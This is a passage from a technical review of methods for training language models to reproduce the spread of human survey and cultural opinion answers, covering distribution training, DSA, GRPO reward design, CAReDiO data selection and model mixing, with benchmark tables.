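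The method also reversed much of the damage from general post-training. The chat version of Llama 2 7B started at 0.308, far worse than blind guessing, because it put most of its probability on one option. Training brought it to 0.109, almost level with the version that had only been pre-trained. On the General Social Survey, the chat version was still clearly worse, at 0.148 against 0.121.

Suh and colleagues checked whether the model's answers depended on the group named in the prompt. People with similar levels of education give similar answers, and their answers differ more as the gap in education grows. The trained model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education after training on only two of them, while the untrained model did not. However, all the groups were American, and each prompt described a group by only one characteristic.

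### Learning from differences between groups

A survey sample contains few people from some groups, and a model that reproduces the sample exactly also reproduces its errors. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* describes a method, DSA, meant to make the model more accurate than its training data. It first trains the model on the observed distributions and then on how the answers shift from one group to another.

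Suppose the sample contains many urban women in their forties but only a dozen rural ones. The researchers take many pairs of groups that differ only in being urban or rural, and compare the answers within each pair at the same percentiles, such as the tenth and the fiftieth. They apply the typical difference to the prediction for the urban women, which gives a target distribution for the rural ones. Training adjusts only the prediction for the smaller group, whose data are less reliable.

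In one test, the researchers drew 4,000 World Values Survey respondents and used their answers to estimate those of the full sample of about 92,000. The small sample alone had a Wasserstein distance of 0.144 from the full sample. Ordinary distribution training of Qwen3 4B reduced the distance to 0.127, and DSA reduced it to 0.109. DSA was closer to the full sample than the small sample was for 97 per cent of the groups, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary distribution training. Across five surveys, the researchers estimate that DSA needs 53 to 69 per cent less real data for similar accuracy. The advantage becomes marginal when the sample is large.

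They also used Cao and colleagues' division of the World Values Survey to test the method on new questions and African countries absent from the training data:

| Qwen3 4B | New questions | New countries | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.138 |
| Distribution training | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.077 |
| DSA | 0.058 | 0.067 | 0.071 |

DSA's advantage over ordinary distribution training is smaller for new countries, probably because differences between groups in one population do not always hold in another. The theory behind the method assumes that background characteristics act independently. If education made people less religious in one country and more religious in another, a shift averaged over both countries would be wrong for each. The method still worked on real surveys, where background characteristics are often correlated, but interactions like this one between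 education and country are common in cultural data and should be tested separately.

### Side effects on other tasks

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, looked for side effects of distribution training. On OpinionQA, training reduced Llama 3.2 1B's average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen.

Choosing one sampling temperature for all questions, without training the model, achieved roughly half of this improvement, reducing the distance to 0.17. Changing the temperature can't correct a model that ranks the answers in the wrong order. But *RADIUS* reports that simulations generally reproduce the ranking of answers more easily than their exact shares, so this correction can still help in some cases.

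Training on one topic nearly always improved the distributions on others. Training on questions about politics or the COVID-19 pandemic helped most with questions about trust in institutions. But the model trained on opinions got worse at most of the MMLU subjects for which Jo shows results. Jo suspects that training on option letters interferes with answering other multiple-choice questions. The model's replies to eight open-ended requests, such as telling a story or explaining the scientific method, did not noticeably change.

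Jo also trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people answered a survey question. When asked to name something people read besides books, for example, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. This training moved the model's answers closer to the human distribution and improved its MMLU results, but made its creative writing worse. About a third of its stories broke off early, and its jokes consistently ended before the punchline, as in a reply that consisted only of "Why did the scarecrow win an award?"

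The most likely reason is that the model had learned to stop after a few words, since every training answer was short. The jokes became more varied when unfinished ones were counted. The damage may therefore come more from the format of the answers than from training the model to match a distribution. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training might prevent it, but Jo did not test this.

### Rewards for popular answers

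Reinforcement learning can also use the shares of people who gave each answer, but the result depends on how the reward is designed. Ziaei tested a GRPO reward for popular answers on Qwen 3.5 9B. The model became more accurate, but its dispersion retention fell to 0.21, and its answers on the importance of family did not vary.

The expected popularity reward is

$$\sum_k q_k\, \frac{p_k}{p_{\max}}$$

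On the education item, the most common answer earns a reward of 1 and the second most common earns 0.63, however often the model gives them. Moving probability from the second answer to the first therefore increases the reward until the model gives only the first.

With KL, the benefit of adding a little probability to option $k$ is proportional to $p_k / q_k$, which shrinks as the model chooses that option more often. For the model in the first table, this ratio is 0.55 for the most common answer and 34 for the second. When the model's distribution matches people's, the ratio is 1 for every option, so moving probability between options brings no benefit.

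Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, build this correction into GRPO. For unordered answers, their reward is the human share minus the model's own recent frequency:

$$R_k = p_k - f_k$$

If the model answers "a top priority" 97 per cent of the time, that answer earns a reward of 0.538 − 0.97 = −0.432, while the second most common answer earns +0.330. These rewards are the values in the first table with the signs reversed, so they push the model in the same direction as distribution training. For ordered answers, the researchers use cumulative shares instead, so that the reward reflects the distance between options.

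The model's answer frequencies are running averages, calculated separately for groups such as women, Republicans and people over a certain age. Each respondent belongs to several groups, and training picks one of those groups at random to score the answer. This avoids estimating a distribution for every combination of characteristics, most of which include too few people.

Ma and colleagues add a second reward, of equal weight, for matching the individual respondent's answer. This pulls the model back towards common answers. In a simplified version of the education example, with unordered options and no information about individuals, the two rewards balance when the model gives the first answer 70 per cent of the time, the second 30 per cent and the others never. Combining the rewards should therefore reduce the narrowing of answers but not remove it.

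The results fit this expectation. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on OpinionQA and tested it by sampling answers for new respondents. To measure differences between groups, they subtracted the overall distribution of answers from each group's distribution, then correlated the model's differences with the human ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that groups differ in the same directions in the model's answers as in the human answers.

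| Method | Accuracy | JSD | Correlation of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall human distribution for everyone | 46.4% | 0.0071 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 4B before training | 39.9% | 0.1688 | 0.22 |
| Training on distributions with KL | 47.2% | 0.0075 | 0.08 |
| Reward for matching the respondent | 51.6% | 0.1036 | 0.30 |
| Both rewards | 52.4% | 0.0679 | 0.33 |

Adding the distribution reward cut JSD by 34.5 per cent without lowering accuracy. On unseen questions, it cut JSD by 14.6 per cent and left accuracy practically unchanged, at 53.1 per cent with the reward and 53.5 without it. The reward for matching respondents also worked much better than in Ziaei's experiment, so the randomness of survey answers does not by itself prevent this kind of training. One difference is that Ma and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model already trained with SFT.

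Distribution training gave by far the lowest JSD of any trained model in the table, but its correlation of group differences fell below that of the untrained model. A method that ignores groups had an even lower JSD, because the American groups in the survey answer most questions so similarly that ignoring their differences barely raises the JSD. The low JSD therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything about the groups.

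This seems to contradict Suh and colleagues, whose trained model did respond to a person's level of education. The two studies used different models, training data and measures, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. The correlation also ignores the size of the differences, so a model that exaggerates them can still score well. Ma and colleagues tested only one model on one American survey. A low JSD might mean more when comparing countries, because their answers often differ much more.

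### Choosing examples that set a culture apart

The methods described so far change what training does with survey answers. *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps ordinary SFT and changes the examples. It looks for questions and answers that are both representative of a culture (people in it widely share the view) and distinctive (people elsewhere would answer differently).

To estimate how representative an answer is, a language model plays a panel of ordinary citizens, cultural experts and researchers from abroad. Each judges how strongly the answer $y$ to question $x$ points to the culture $c$:

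$$\Delta = \log p(c \mid x, y) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

If reading the answer raises a panel member's estimate that the text is about China from 20 to 80 per cent, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If the estimate rises only to 25 per cent, the score is 0.22. The method averages these scores over the panel.

The model also answers the question for other cultures to estimate how distinctive the answer is. An answer scores well if its embedding is close to that of the target culture's answer and far from those of the other cultures' answers. The method selects the best-scoring answer, rewrites the question to bring out more of what made it score well, and repeats. One theme it produced for China was filial piety, the duty to respect and care for one's parents.

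Yao and colleagues compared the resulting data with earlier datasets for 15 cultures, generally using 1,000 examples per culture. The table shows their main comparison for Llama 3.1 8B. CulturalBench tests knowledge, and its hard version requires the model to judge all four options correctly. PRISM contains open questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the replies from 1 to 5 for cultural fit. GlobalOpinionQA measures how often the model picks a country's most common answer to questions from Pew's international surveys.

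| Method | CulturalBench, easy | CulturalBench, hard | PRISM | GlobalOpinionQA | World Values Survey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.8 | 36.8 | 2.05 | 54.5 | 61.1 | 52.45 |
| Role-play prompt | 68.8 | 38.6 | 3.58 | 54.1 | 63.9 | 59.39 |
| CultureLLM | 71.9 | 37.4 | 3.37 | 56.1 | 62.6 | 59.05 |
| CulturePark | 69.5 | 38.7 | 2.79 | 56.5 | 61.2 | 56.32 |
| CultureSPA | 69.1 | 38.2 | 2.81 | 54.1 | 58.5 | 55.24 |
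| CAReDiO | 71.4 | 40.0 | 4.21 | 56.0 | 63.9 | 63.07 |

Prompting the model to act as a chatbot that knows the country's culture well did slightly better on average than training it on CultureLLM's data. The same was true for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 27B. CAReDiO beat the prompt in every case, but by only one point for GPT-4.1.

Most of CAReDiO's lead on Llama comes from PRISM, whose rating is multiplied by 20 before it is averaged in. Without PRISM, the averages would be 56.4 for the role-play prompt, 57.0 for CultureLLM and 57.8 for CAReDiO. The rating also suits a method that looks for distinctive answers. On the scale Yao and colleagues gave their human raters, a reply that would fit any culture receives only a 2. Still, raters from the United States, China, Japan and Poland preferred CAReDiO's replies to those of the other methods, so the advantage does not depend on an automatic judge.

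CAReDiO also sharpened the differences between neighbouring cultures. Models trained for China, Japan and Korea should agree with the majority in their own country more often than with the majorities in the other two. This advantage averaged 5.3 points with CAReDiO and 2.4 with CulturePark. Adilazuarda and colleagues found a similar benefit from adding stories about social norms to survey data.

None of these tests measures disagreement within a country. The method could well reduce how much of that disagreement the model reproduces, because a view held by a third of Chinese people is unlikely to score as representative. Selecting for distinctiveness could also exaggerate differences between countries by leaving out what they have in common. A model trained on many examples of filial piety may give useful advice about Chinese family expectations but poorly simulate Chinese people who reject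 them.

### Correcting the answers after training

Ziaei also tried to restore variety without further training, by mixing answers from two models. Each simulated respondent has a 95 per cent chance of being answered for by Tulu 3 70B, trained on survey answers with DPO, and otherwise gets an answer from the untrained Qwen 3.5 9B. Ziaei chose this proportion using a fifth of the test data and measured the result on the rest.

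| Measure | Tulu alone | With 5% of answers from Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Dispersion retention, all countries | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Dispersion retention, Nigeria | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Dispersion retention, Indonesia | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Dispersion retention, Britain | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The lower Wasserstein distance suggests a small but real improvement. The rise in retention is less impressive than it looks, because a few outlying answers can greatly increase the spread. Suppose Tulu answers 1 to the question about wife-beating for every Nigerian and the second model always answers 6. If 5 per cent of answers came from the second model, the standard deviation would be 1.09, or 55 per cent of the human value for Nigeria. Yet 95 per cent of the simulated Nigerians would still answer 1, and the rest would all answer 6.

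The results for larger shares confirm that more spread is not always better. On the data used to choose the proportion, taking half of the answers from each model gave nearly perfect retention (0.98), but accuracy fell from 56.5 to 45.9 per cent and the Wasserstein distance rose from 0.60 to 0.70.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a more systematic form of mixing, called P2P. P2P leaves the language model unchanged and uses regression on survey data to weight several simulated respondents for each country. It can predict answers to new questions, but only for countries that already have survey data.

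Another option is to sample answers from percentages that the model states, as Ziaei did with GPT-4o. On 2,130 test items, dispersion retention rose from 0.61 to 1.34 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.63 to 0.57, but accuracy fell from 51.2 to 39.5 per cent. Even a faithful sampler would have lost some of that accuracy.

The method worked well on the question about wife-beating, where retention rose from 0 to 1.02, but not on the question about the importance of family. It also closed the gap in retention between Western and other countries, although the answers for both groups had about a third more spread than people's answers do. A milder prompt, which asked GPT-4o to answer as one randomly drawn person rather than the most typical one, raised retention only to 0.68 and still lowered accuracy by six points.

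The percentages a model writes out are not always better than the probabilities it assigns to the options. Suh and colleagues tested four models without fine-tuning them. When given five examples and asked to write out a distribution, all four did worse on OpinionQA than with the best ordinary prompt. Nobody has tried Ziaei's version on a culturally fine-tuned model, so it is unknown whether such a model can still describe disagreement that its single answers leave out.

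### What does each method preserve?

The methods succeed at different things, and many of the relevant tests are missing:

| Method | Spread within a group | Differences between groups | Behaviour outside surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution training | Can reach human levels with enough data | Conflicting results | Open replies unchanged after opinion training, but knowledge scores fell |
| DSA | Distributions closer to the survey than with ordinary distribution training | Part of the training target | Not tested |
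| Reward for popular answers | Mostly lost | Not tested | Not tested |
| Both of Ma and colleagues' rewards | Distributions better than with an accuracy reward alone | Slightly better | Not tested |
| CAReDiO | Not tested | Sharper for China, Japan and Korea | Better cultural knowledge and open replies |
| Mixing two models | Partly restored, perhaps with noise | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stated distributions | Restored, often to excess | Not tested | Not tested |

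Distribution training is the best starting point for simulating a survey, and DSA is a promising addition when some groups are small. A pollster who needs to know how groups differ should measure those differences separately, because a model can match the overall distribution without reproducing them. CAReDiO has the better evidence for use in an assistant, since its tests include open questions and ratings by people from the cultures concerned.

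A developer who needs both accuracy and variety could train two adapters for the same model and switch between them. One adapter for both would be more convenient, and the objectives are technically compatible because the KL loss applies to the option letters of survey questions, while SFT on cultural examples applies to the words of longer replies. But the two kinds of data could have conflicting effects on the model, since survey distributions include the minority views that CAReDiO's selection tends to leave out.
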